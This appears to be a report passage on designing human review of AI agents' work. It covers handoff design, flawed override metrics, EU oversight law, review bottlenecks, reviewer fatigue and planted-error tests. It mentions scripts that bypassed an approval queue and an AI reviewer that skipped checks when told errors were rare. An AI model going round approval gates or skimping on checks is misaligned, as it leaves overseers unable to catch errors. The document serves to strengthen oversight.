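A reviewer can have a full set of actions to choose from and still have no control. Jarmak uses four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 framework by Sterz and colleagues. The reviewer must be able to change the outcome, must get the information they need before the decision takes effect, must use their own judgment, and must intend to oversee. A forced default or an impossible workload can keep the reviewer from using their own judgment even when the other three conditions hold.

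In the payment case, the payments lead can release the code but doesn't set fees. If the handoff goes only to them, they may approve a fee they have no way to confirm. The finance department knows the fee but can't release code, so the "refer" action lets finance settle the fee and leaves the release to the payments lead.

The only way to find out whether a reviewer has control is to try a rejection. Jarmak built an approval queue for decisions that agents were not allowed to make, and an audit then found ways around it. When a required component was missing, some scripts carried on as if no approval were needed. The company should run the same kind of test on a copy of its system by rejecting a harmless change and checking that nothing releases it, then repeat the test with the approval software switched off.

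Reviewers also need to act while they can still change the result. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, where human workers could take over chats from an AI agent. When a chat exceeded the agent's abilities, a takeover could compensate, though it took extra time. Takeovers were much less effective once the customer was upset. Workers who stepped in before the software prompted them could resolve the problem and partly repair the customer's mood. Because they chose when to step in, those chats may have been easier to rescue. The result is still a reason to let reviewers stop a system without waiting for a handoff.

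Emergencies sometimes require skipping a review. Jarmak would allow this if someone records who authorised it and why, what it covers, what evidence was available and what must happen afterwards. Without such a record, people under pressure may come to treat the review as optional.

An organisation shouldn't hold a reviewer responsible for an outcome they couldn't change. If the payments lead has ten seconds per case and no access to the fee schedule, putting their name on the approval only makes the decision look safer. The company should either give them the access and time or move the responsibility to someone who has both.

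### When rejecting is harder than approving

In many review tools, approving takes one click, while rejecting means writing an explanation, answering the author's objections and perhaps fixing the problem. This gives a mildly suspicious reviewer a reason to let the case through. The Therac-25 operator could resume a paused treatment with one key, but investigating the malfunction would have meant interrupting the treatment and finding someone who understood the code.

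Jarmak cites five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which people accepted fewer wrong AI answers when checking was easier or the stakes were higher. Those experiments varied the effort of checking, so it is an inference that people also accept more wrong answers when rejecting them takes more effort. The inference seems safe, since harder checking and harder rejection both add work for the person who disagrees.

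The company can reduce the imbalance by having software do the work that follows a rejection. In the payment case, one click could restore the old value, keep the release blocked and create the repair task with the evidence attached. Whether reviewers approve or reject the change, the software should also ask them to briefly justify the decision by citing the passage that shows what the fee was. This makes approval slightly slower, which is reasonable for code that sets what customers pay but would be a nuisance for trivial edits.

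### What the system learns from a decision

Suppose the reviewer rejects the edit because the fee increase covers only foreign cards. The agent had searched the project for a fee schedule and found none. The best fix may be to add a link to the current schedule so the next agent can find it. No one could work out that fix from a record that contained only the word "rejected".

When a reviewer edits an agent's work, CHAP records the original, the changes, the final version and the reviewer's reason. An optional field marks whether the reviewer kept the agent's decision and expressed it better, or replaced it with a different one. For example, an editor who softens the wording of a refund letter keeps the decision, while a lawyer who changes a liability limit from 12 months of fees to 24 replaces it. Frequent rewording suggests that the agent communicates badly, and frequent replacement suggests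 that its judgment is poor.

Feedback can also spread a reviewer's mistake. In the parental leave example, the assistant saves an answer that someone on the team gave in thirty seconds and presents it to later employees as company policy. If the answer is wrong, everyone who later asks the same question will get it too, so whoever is responsible for the policy should confirm the answer before the assistant reuses it.

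Override rates are tempting as a measure of how often an agent is wrong, but they depend on the reviewers as well. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *s* the chance that a reviewer overrides a wrong one, and *f* the chance that they override a right one:

Override rate = e × s + (1 − e) × f

Suppose 10% of an agent's outputs are wrong, and reviewers override 60% of those and 5% of the correct ones. The override rate is 6% + 4.5% = 10.5%. This is close to the true error rate only by coincidence, since 43% of the overrides are mistaken. If the reviewers get tired and override 30% of the wrong outputs and 2% of the correct ones, the override rate falls to 4.8%. The agent then appears to make fewer than half as many errors as before, although its error rate is still 10%.

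Approval rates have a similar weakness. Jarmak describes a reviewer who approves every database query, but only after correcting its time range or target. The approval rate is 100%, yet the agent would repeat the same errors if it worked alone. Counting only unedited approvals solves this problem, but small samples still make the rate uncertain. Nine unedited approvals out of 10 and 90 out of 100 both give a rate of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 60% to 98% for the first and 83% to 94% for the second.

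Companies may use these rates to decide when an agent no longer needs approval. Jarmak reports that one practitioner suggested a 95% threshold, and notes that no measurements support it. A good record on one kind of action is also weak evidence that an agent will handle another safely. An agent that has safely restarted a service hundreds of times may still be dangerous if it can delete data.

Later outcomes are better evidence than the reviewer's click. The company should link refunds, withdrawn releases and customer complaints to the decision that led to them, even months later. It should also have a second person recheck a sample of overrides, as it does for approvals, because a mistaken override rarely causes a complaint.

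### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets out what people must be able to do when they oversee a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. The provider must design the system so that, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, these people can:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
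- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure

Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

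These duties do not apply yet. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, a new regulation postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for high-risk systems in eight listed areas, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products, such as medical devices. The oversight requirements did not change. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the reform mainly allowed more time and left the Act's excessive demands in place.

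Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. When it permits such a decision under a contract or with consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result. Adding a token reviewer doesn't exempt an organisation from the rule. Under guidance from European regulators, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 uses the phrase "meaningful human involvement" for a similar test.

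Neither Article 14 nor Article 22 specifies a format for handoffs, a minimum review time or a default for unanswered requests. A reviewer could have all the powers on the list and still lack the evidence needed to use them. Jarmak cites a 2022 study by Green, who compared 41 government policies on human oversight with research on how people use automated systems. Green concluded that people generally can't perform the oversight these policies assign them.

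The payment case probably falls outside both sets of rules, since a coding agent that edits a fee test is not in a high-risk category and a 30-cent overcharge does not seriously affect a person. The company still needs a reviewer who can stop the release, because it would overcharge customers.

### The complete payment handoff

The finished handoff fits on one screen. Italics mark links to the source.

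In this example, an agent changed the expected fee in a payment test from $2.90 to $3.20 without changing the payment code. Nine of the last 109 flags for this kind of change were real problems. The payments lead must decide whether the fee for a $100 domestic card payment was $3.20 on 1 October. The announcement raises the card fee to $3.20 on that date, but the fee schedule lists $3.20 for foreign cards and $2.90 for domestic ones. Emails and customer contracts were not searched. The reviewer chooses one of three answers and cites a passage to support it. "Yes" accepts the edit and releases the code, and customers will need refunds if that answer is wrong. With "No", the reviewer enters the correct fee and an engineer repairs the code while the release stays blocked. "Cannot tell, or something else" sends the case to finance to investigate, and the release stays blocked. If the payments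 lead doesn't answer by 5 p.m. the next day, the case goes to the deputy and the release stays blocked. The software's verdict appears after the reviewer answers.

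## When review becomes a bottleneck and when it multiplies effort

The assistant in the court study saved reviewers about a quarter of their time. A similar saving would cut the 25-minute payment review to about 18.5 minutes. The one-screen handoff might cut it to 4 minutes, but that figure is hypothetical and probably optimistic. The value of either saving depends on how many cases arrive and what happens to those nobody reviews.

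### Delays near full capacity

A reviewer with 360 minutes a day can decide 14.4 cases at 25 minutes each, or 90 cases at 4 minutes each. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from a case's arrival to the decision, in working days, is:

Delay = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

Both capacity and arrivals are in cases per day.

| Arrivals per day | 25 minutes a case | 18.5 minutes a case | 4 minutes a case |
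| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 0.42 days | 0.13 days | 0.01 days |
| 14 | 2.5 days | 0.18 days | 0.01 days |
| 20 | Backlog grows by 5.6 cases a day | Backlog grows by 0.5 cases a day | 0.01 days |

When each case takes 25 minutes to review, an increase from 12 to 14 cases a day makes the delay six times as long, because a reviewer who is almost fully booked has little time to catch up after a busy morning. At 14 cases a day, a handoff that saves even a quarter of the review time cuts the delay from two and a half days to about an hour.

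The formula assumes that one reviewer takes the cases in order, that cases arrive at random, and that review times vary widely around their average. If every review took exactly 25 minutes, the delay with 14 arrivals would be about 1.3 days. If agents finished their work in batches overnight, the delay would be longer. The formula also assumes that reviewers work no faster when the queue is long, but they may start to skim.

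### Trading accuracy for coverage

A faster review may also catch less. Suppose 10% of cases are bad, a 25-minute review catches 90% of them, and a 4-minute review catches 70%:

| Arrivals per day | Bad cases | Caught at 25 minutes a case | Caught at 4 minutes a case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 1.2 | 1.08 | 0.84 |
| 18.5 | 1.85 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 90 | 9 | 1.30 | 6.3 |

With 12 arrivals, the slow reviewer reaches every case and catches more. With 90, the slow reviewer still reaches only 14.4 and leaves the rest unread. The fast review catches more once arrivals exceed:

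14.4 × 0.9 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 18.5 cases a day

The share of bad cases doesn't affect this threshold. Speed pays when cases would otherwise go unreviewed, and below the threshold it costs catches. (A reviewer with exactly 90 arrivals would have no slack at all, so a real company would want a second one.)

This comparison assumes that unread cases go through, but in the payment handoff they stay blocked. The slow reviewer there would let through only 0.14 bad cases a day, compared with 2.7 for the fast one, although the backlog would grow by about 76 cases a day. A company with that backlog would probably soon start approving cases unread.

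The reviewer can also mix the two speeds. Reviewing forty cases at 4 minutes each takes 160 minutes, which leaves time to read the full session for the eight most doubtful cases.

### What happened when companies wrote more code

Coding agents have put many companies above the threshold. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites a GitHub report that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month by June 2026.

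*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. The company reached its target after ten months. Total pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received substantive human review fell from 39% to 21%, and approvals without comment doubled.

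If those figures cover the same period, reviewers gave substantive attention to about two thirds more pull requests than before, while the number that didn't get it roughly quadrupled. So the reviewers were not doing less work, and a handoff that let them cover more cases would have been valuable there.

The share of pull requests later reversed did not rise. This is only mildly reassuring, because people reverse a change only after they notice something wrong with it. He and colleagues acknowledge that counts of reversals and follow-up fixes miss some defects, outages and maintenance problems.

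A much larger study found that reviewers generally responded to more code by reviewing for longer. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used activity records from Jellyfish, a company that sells software for tracking engineering work. They compared changes at firms that adopted AI coding tools with changes at firms that adopted them later or not at all. In their August version, coding agents increased pull requests by 23%. A November update added data up to August 2026 and covered 655 firms. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports its main results:

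| Outcome | Change after a firm adopted coding agents |
| --- | --- |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Wait for a reviewer to start | +59.9% |
| Time in active review | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Completed tasks | +13.7%, borderline significant |
| Reported bugs per developer | No significant change |

In the simple queue, if a reviewer's caseload rose by 35.7% from 10 cases a day, the delay would rise from 0.23 days to about 1.2. The firms' delays rose far less, likely in part because they moved people into review. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on review rose by 43.4% while labour spent on coding fell by 22.7%.

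Reviewers in the same organisation can also read some changes more closely and let others through without review. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, another analytics vendor. From each organisation's period of lowest AI use to its period of highest use, the median time in review rose by 441.5%, and merges without any review rose by 31.3%.

The firms in Chen and Stratton's data pay to analyse their engineering work, so they may be more disciplined than most. Woodruff also points out that bug reports don't measure outages. Still, the unchanged bug count fits his view that reviewers were catching the problems in the extra code.

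### How much a better handoff could add

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how much extra code reaches users when developers adopt AI tools. It compared more than 100,000 developers on GitHub with similarly active developers from a year earlier. Adopting three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, increased saved code changes by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and releases by only 30%.

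Their explanation is that each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and that one can't easily replace the other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that people and AI output are useful only in fixed proportions. If *X* is the code coming in and *H* is the work that people can do on it, and both matter equally, that elasticity gives:

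Output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The equal weights are only for illustration. With them, output changes as follows:

| | People as productive as before | People a third more productive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same amount of code | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| Twice as much code | 1.21 | 1.54 |

Doubling only the amount of code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. A handoff that saved a quarter of people's time would make them a third more productive, which would add 12% to output before the code doubled and 27% afterwards. A handoff can therefore multiply effort, because the same improvement adds more to output when machines produce more.

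The calculation assumes that all the human work is review. People also manage releases and decide what to build, and a review handoff won't speed up that work. Demirer and colleagues also found that four app marketplaces gained new apps without an increase in total use, so some of the extra software may not have been worth releasing. They could judge quality only indirectly, and their data leave out software that companies build for internal use.

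Neither Demirer and colleagues nor Chen and Stratton varied what reviewers received, so their results show where the bottleneck is but not that a better handoff would ease it. Reviews in Chen and Stratton's data may have taken longer because reviewers had to work out what an agent had done, and a handoff could save much of that time. But if reviewers spent the extra time sending back bad code, the company would gain more from better code. In the August version, a larger share of changes needed revision after firms adopted agents, which suggests that bad code was at least part of the problem.

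A company could measure how the full handoff affects review by randomly giving it to some reviewers and the usual pull request to others, then comparing the time they take and the errors they catch.

### Reviewers who already know the system

According to Woodruff, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews in Chen and Stratton's data. He concludes that review capacity depends on how many people understand each part of a system, and that a company can't simply buy more of that understanding.

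This is a serious objection to the 90-case calculation. A handoff can supply the facts of a case, but an experienced engineer may notice that a change will break something the handoff doesn't mention. A newcomer with four minutes will probably miss it.

However, the 82.8% describes who did the reviews, not who could have done them. Many companies assign changes to the code's maintainers even when a question doesn't require their knowledge. Someone in finance who has never read the code can settle the payment case, even if the engineer who knows the code best can't.

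Separating questions that need scarce knowledge from those that don't saves time for the people who have that knowledge. Suppose 30 cases arrive each day, and 10 of them need an engineer who knows the system. At 25 minutes each, that engineer could review only about 14 cases in a six-hour day. If colleagues use handoffs to decide the other 20 at 4 minutes each, the engineer needs 250 minutes and the colleagues need 80 in total.

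It is hard to tell which group a case belongs in. A handoff about the fee may leave out a problem with the code, which the colleague in finance would have no reason to look for. The company should therefore have the engineer recheck a random sample of the cases that went to others. If the engineer often finds problems outside the stated question, too many cases are going to people without the necessary background.

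### Reviewers who make good work worse

A second objection is that people may lower the quality of strong AI output. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, ran a trial with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Each had access to one of 13 language models or worked without AI, and experts graded the results. On analytical tasks that required no outside tools, the average grades were:

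| Who did the task | Grade out of 7 |
| --- | --- |
| People alone | 3.52 |
| Weakest models alone | About 3.3 to 3.7 |
| People with a model | About 4.35, whichever model they had |
| Best models alone | Above 6 |

People improved on the weak models' work, but with the best models they turned in worse work than the model would have produced alone. They had good reason to want the higher grade, since a 5 or above doubled their pay. Perhaps they couldn't tell that the model's answer was better than their own.

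The participants used a chatbot to help with a task rather than reviewing its work, and nothing required them to start from the model's complete answer. With only 13 models, the data also can't rule out that better models helped people a little. But a reviewer who rewrites an AI report could do the same kind of damage, and current models are stronger than those in the trial.

Limiting what the reviewer can change partly solves this. In the payment handoff, the reviewer answers one question and chooses an action, so they can't make a good report worse. They can still reject a correct edit, so where the system errs less often than the reviewer, the company should let the system decide all but a random sample of cases. The exception is when the law or the stakes require a person to decide.

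### When checking costs more than it saves

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) describes two analysts who receive the same AI draft of a brief that takes 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks the draft, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft and accepts it in six minutes. The second analyst saves more recorded time, but someone else will have to deal with the wrong figures.

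To compare such cases, Lijo divides the time saved by the extra errors that get through:

Break-even cost of an error = minutes saved per case ÷ extra missed errors per case

The 4-minute payment review saves 21 minutes per case compared with the 25-minute review. It misses 30% of bad cases instead of 10%, and a tenth of cases are bad, so it misses 0.02 more errors per case. It breaks even if a missed error costs as much as 21 ÷ 0.02 = 1,050 minutes of review, or $1,680 if a 25-minute review costs $40. A wrong fee costs $2,000, so the faster review loses money when the reviewer could have given every case 25 minutes. It would need to catch about 73% of bad cases, instead of 70%, to break even.

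Checking also limits how much time AI can save overall. Lijo uses figures from GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, in which an expert took 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review someone else's version. GPT-5 wrote a draft in about 4.5 minutes. Even if every draft were perfect, reviewing them all would limit the speedup to:

404 ÷ (4.5 + 109) ≈ 3.6 times

Even a model that drafted instantly would raise the limit only to 3.7, while cutting the review to 30 minutes would raise it to 11.7.

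### Why easier checking can improve quality

Lijo also uses search theory to work out how long a person should check. Let *k* be the average time it takes to find an error that is there. The chance of finding it within *V* minutes is then 1 − e^(−V/k). Let *q* be the share of drafts with an error, *c* the cost of missing one and *R* the cost of repairing one, both in minutes. Checking is worthwhile only if *q* is above a threshold:

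q₀ = k ÷ (c − R)

Above the threshold, the best checking time is:

V = k × ln(q ÷ q₀)

A person who checks for that long lets errors through at the rate *q*₀, which does not depend on *q*. So a better model saves this person time without reducing the errors that get through, at least until the model is good enough not to need checking. Making errors easier to find does reduce them. Suppose 10% of drafts contain an error, missing one costs 600 minutes, and repairing one takes 10:

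| | Errors take 5 minutes to find | Errors take 2.5 minutes to find |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best checking time | 12.3 minutes | 7.9 minutes |
| Drafts with a missed error | 0.85% | 0.42% |

A handoff that takes reviewers straight to the relevant passage can therefore improve both speed and accuracy, provided they use some of the time saved to keep checking. Reviewers who stop as soon as the case looks familiar will be faster but no more accurate.

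Real reviewers don't know *q* exactly, and an optimistic guess loses time. In Lijo's model, someone who believes errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes of visible work per draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the missed errors are included. A clean, professional-looking handoff could encourage such optimism.

Lijo tested how optimism affects AI reviewers, using Claude Sonnet 5.5 to check briefs with nine financial figures each. The reviewer could look up the source of any figure at a stated cost. In one test, 30% of the drafts contained an error. When told the true rate, the reviewer looked up at least one figure in each of 40 reviews, and no errors got through. When told the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure remained in 22.5% of the briefs. Adding a warning to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped.

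Across the three versions, all 20 reviews that opened a source line exposing the mistake corrected it, and all 16 missed errors came from reviews that never opened such a line. People are less consistent, but in the study of programmers by Dissanayake and colleagues, most of those who produced evidence of a hidden defect also recognised it. Getting reviewers to look at the right evidence seems to matter more than helping them interpret it, at least for errors that a single source can expose.

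Some reviews aren't worth doing. Lijo also had the same reviewer check drafts from a cheaper model, Claude Haiku 5.5, and compared this with having Sonnet write the briefs alone. Haiku's drafts contained no errors, so the reviewer had none to find. Neither method let an error through, but the combination of Haiku's draft and Sonnet's review was 3.2 times slower than letting Sonnet do the whole job, at 2.2 times the price.

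The company can calculate when a payment review is worth its cost. If catching a wrong fee saves $2,000, a 25-minute review that costs $40 and catches 90% of wrong fees is worth doing when more than 40 ÷ (0.9 × 2,000) = 2.2% of cases are bad. A 4-minute review that costs $6.40 and catches 70% is worth doing above about 0.5%, so it makes sense in more cases. The calculation should also include the cost of preparing the handoff, especially if a person writes it.

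Before the company stops reviewing a kind of case, it needs evidence that errors are rarer than the threshold. By Lijo's rule, the number of cases it needs to check without finding an error is about 3 divided by the threshold. That is about 135 cases for the 25-minute review and about 650 for the 4-minute review.

### Fatigue and loss of skill

Making ninety decisions a day could also wear the reviewer out. At that volume, the 4-minute review needs to catch only 14.4% of bad cases to match the slow review's daily catch, so its catch rate could fall a long way before it lost its advantage. But the catch rate in Anthropic's test of approval prompts was even lower, at 13.6%. At that rate, the fast reviewer would catch 1.2 bad cases a day, fewer than the 1.3 that the slow reviewer catches among 14.4 cases.

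In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing AI systems damages the abilities that oversight requires. The immediate problem is approval fatigue. Over time, people who no longer do the work may also lose the skill to judge it, as Bainbridge warned about industrial operators, and newcomers may never acquire that skill.

Companies often use people's approvals to train and evaluate AI systems, which can create a feedback loop. A tired reviewer may approve anything that reads well, so training on those approvals rewards systems for confident summaries that are easy to skim. Reviewers then have even less reason to look closely.

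This is a position paper with no new data. Some of the evidence it cites for lost skills comes from people's own accounts or from other kinds of work, such as essay writing, so it is unclear how quickly reviewers of agents would lose theirs. But the concern applies to handoffs in particular because reconstruction, though tedious, is how reviewers learn what agents do and how their work goes wrong. Someone who has only seen finished handoffs may not notice when one leaves out the important claim.

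Mitchell and colleagues think better tools are necessary but not enough to solve the problem, because an explanation depends on the reader's judgment and no interface can relieve exhaustion after a long session. Organisations also need to schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, and have them regularly do the underlying work without AI.

This can take little time. A reviewer who reconstructs two cases a week from the raw log, at 25 minutes each, spends less than 3% of their review time on it. If they do this before opening the handoff, the company also learns what the handoff left out. Breaks take more time, but a fast handoff makes room for them. Reviewing sixty cases at 4 minutes each takes four hours and still yields 4.2 catches a day at the 70% rate, over three times as many as the slow review.

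### Telling faster review from emptier review

A company that tracks only time to approval can't tell whether review has become more efficient or has stopped happening. Woodruff notes that automatic approval shortens this time just as a real improvement would. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) found that projects closed pull requests from Codex about ten times faster than those from people, and questions how thorough those reviews were. Codex's pull requests may also have closed faster because the changes were simpler.

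The pressure to speed up will probably grow. In Chen and Stratton's simulation, as Woodruff reports it, software output rises 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, and 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding does. Companies therefore need measures that respond differently to the two kinds of speed:

| Measure | Review is faster | Review is emptier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planted errors that reviewers catch | Steady or higher | Lower |
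| Cases in which the reviewer opens the deciding evidence | Steady or higher | Lower |
| Extra time on difficult cases | Still present | Mostly gone |
| Errors that surface after approval | Steady or lower | Higher, perhaps months later |

Planting errors is the most direct way to test whether review catches mistakes. In the payment case, the company could insert a deliberately wrong test edit and see whether the reviewer rejects it, with a safeguard that keeps the edit out of the live system. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) recommends planting flaws throughout the agents' work and counting those that get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. This tests the detector that triggers review as well as the reviewers. If the detector flags 90% of the planted errors and reviewers catch 70% of those, 37% get through. Testing only the reviewers would miss the 10% that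 the detector never flagged.

The test also needs good cases, because a reviewer could catch every planted error by rejecting everything. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) used 65 planted defects and 69 harmless changes to test checks on scientific code. Forty-seven of the defects reached a review by an AI model. The models under test caught 31 to 46 of these and wrongly rejected 0 to 40 of the harmless changes. The models that caught the most defects also wrongly rejected the most harmless changes, although many of their objections identified real weaknesses that nobody had planted.

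That study also checked whether the reviewer rejected a change for the right reason. The chosen model had the right reason for 44 of the 46 defects it rejected. Human reviewers need the same check, because someone who rejects the payment edit over its formatting has not caught the wrong fee.

Errors that nobody planted are useful too. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes recording whether people found each defect during review, after review or in production, along with its severity and the kind of review the work had received. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* divides the time to fix a problem into three parts: from the agent's action to the flag, from the flag to the review, and from the review to the fix. Shortening the wait between flag and review may require more reviewers or faster handoffs. If the long delay comes before the flag, a better handoff won't help, because the case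 hasn't reached anyone yet.

Companies can also compare how much human work different systems need to reach the same standard. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems that were almost equally accurate on their own. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review for 39.2% of its work and the other for 29.6%. The same method would work for two handoff designs. A company would set the share of planted errors that reviewers must catch, then compare how many minutes reviewers need with each design.

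Any of these measures can mislead once reviewers know about it. A reviewer who has to open the fee schedule can click the link without reading it. Planted errors are harder to game if they look like real ones and reviewers don't know when to expect them. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that tracking reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, which a company could misuse to judge individual performance.

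Measuring a reviewer's catch rate with planted errors also takes time. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate is about 48% to 85%, too wide to show whether the rate has fallen. With 140 out of 200, the interval narrows to 63% to 76%. Most companies would have to combine results from several reviewers to get that many, which makes the measure less useful for judging any one reviewer.
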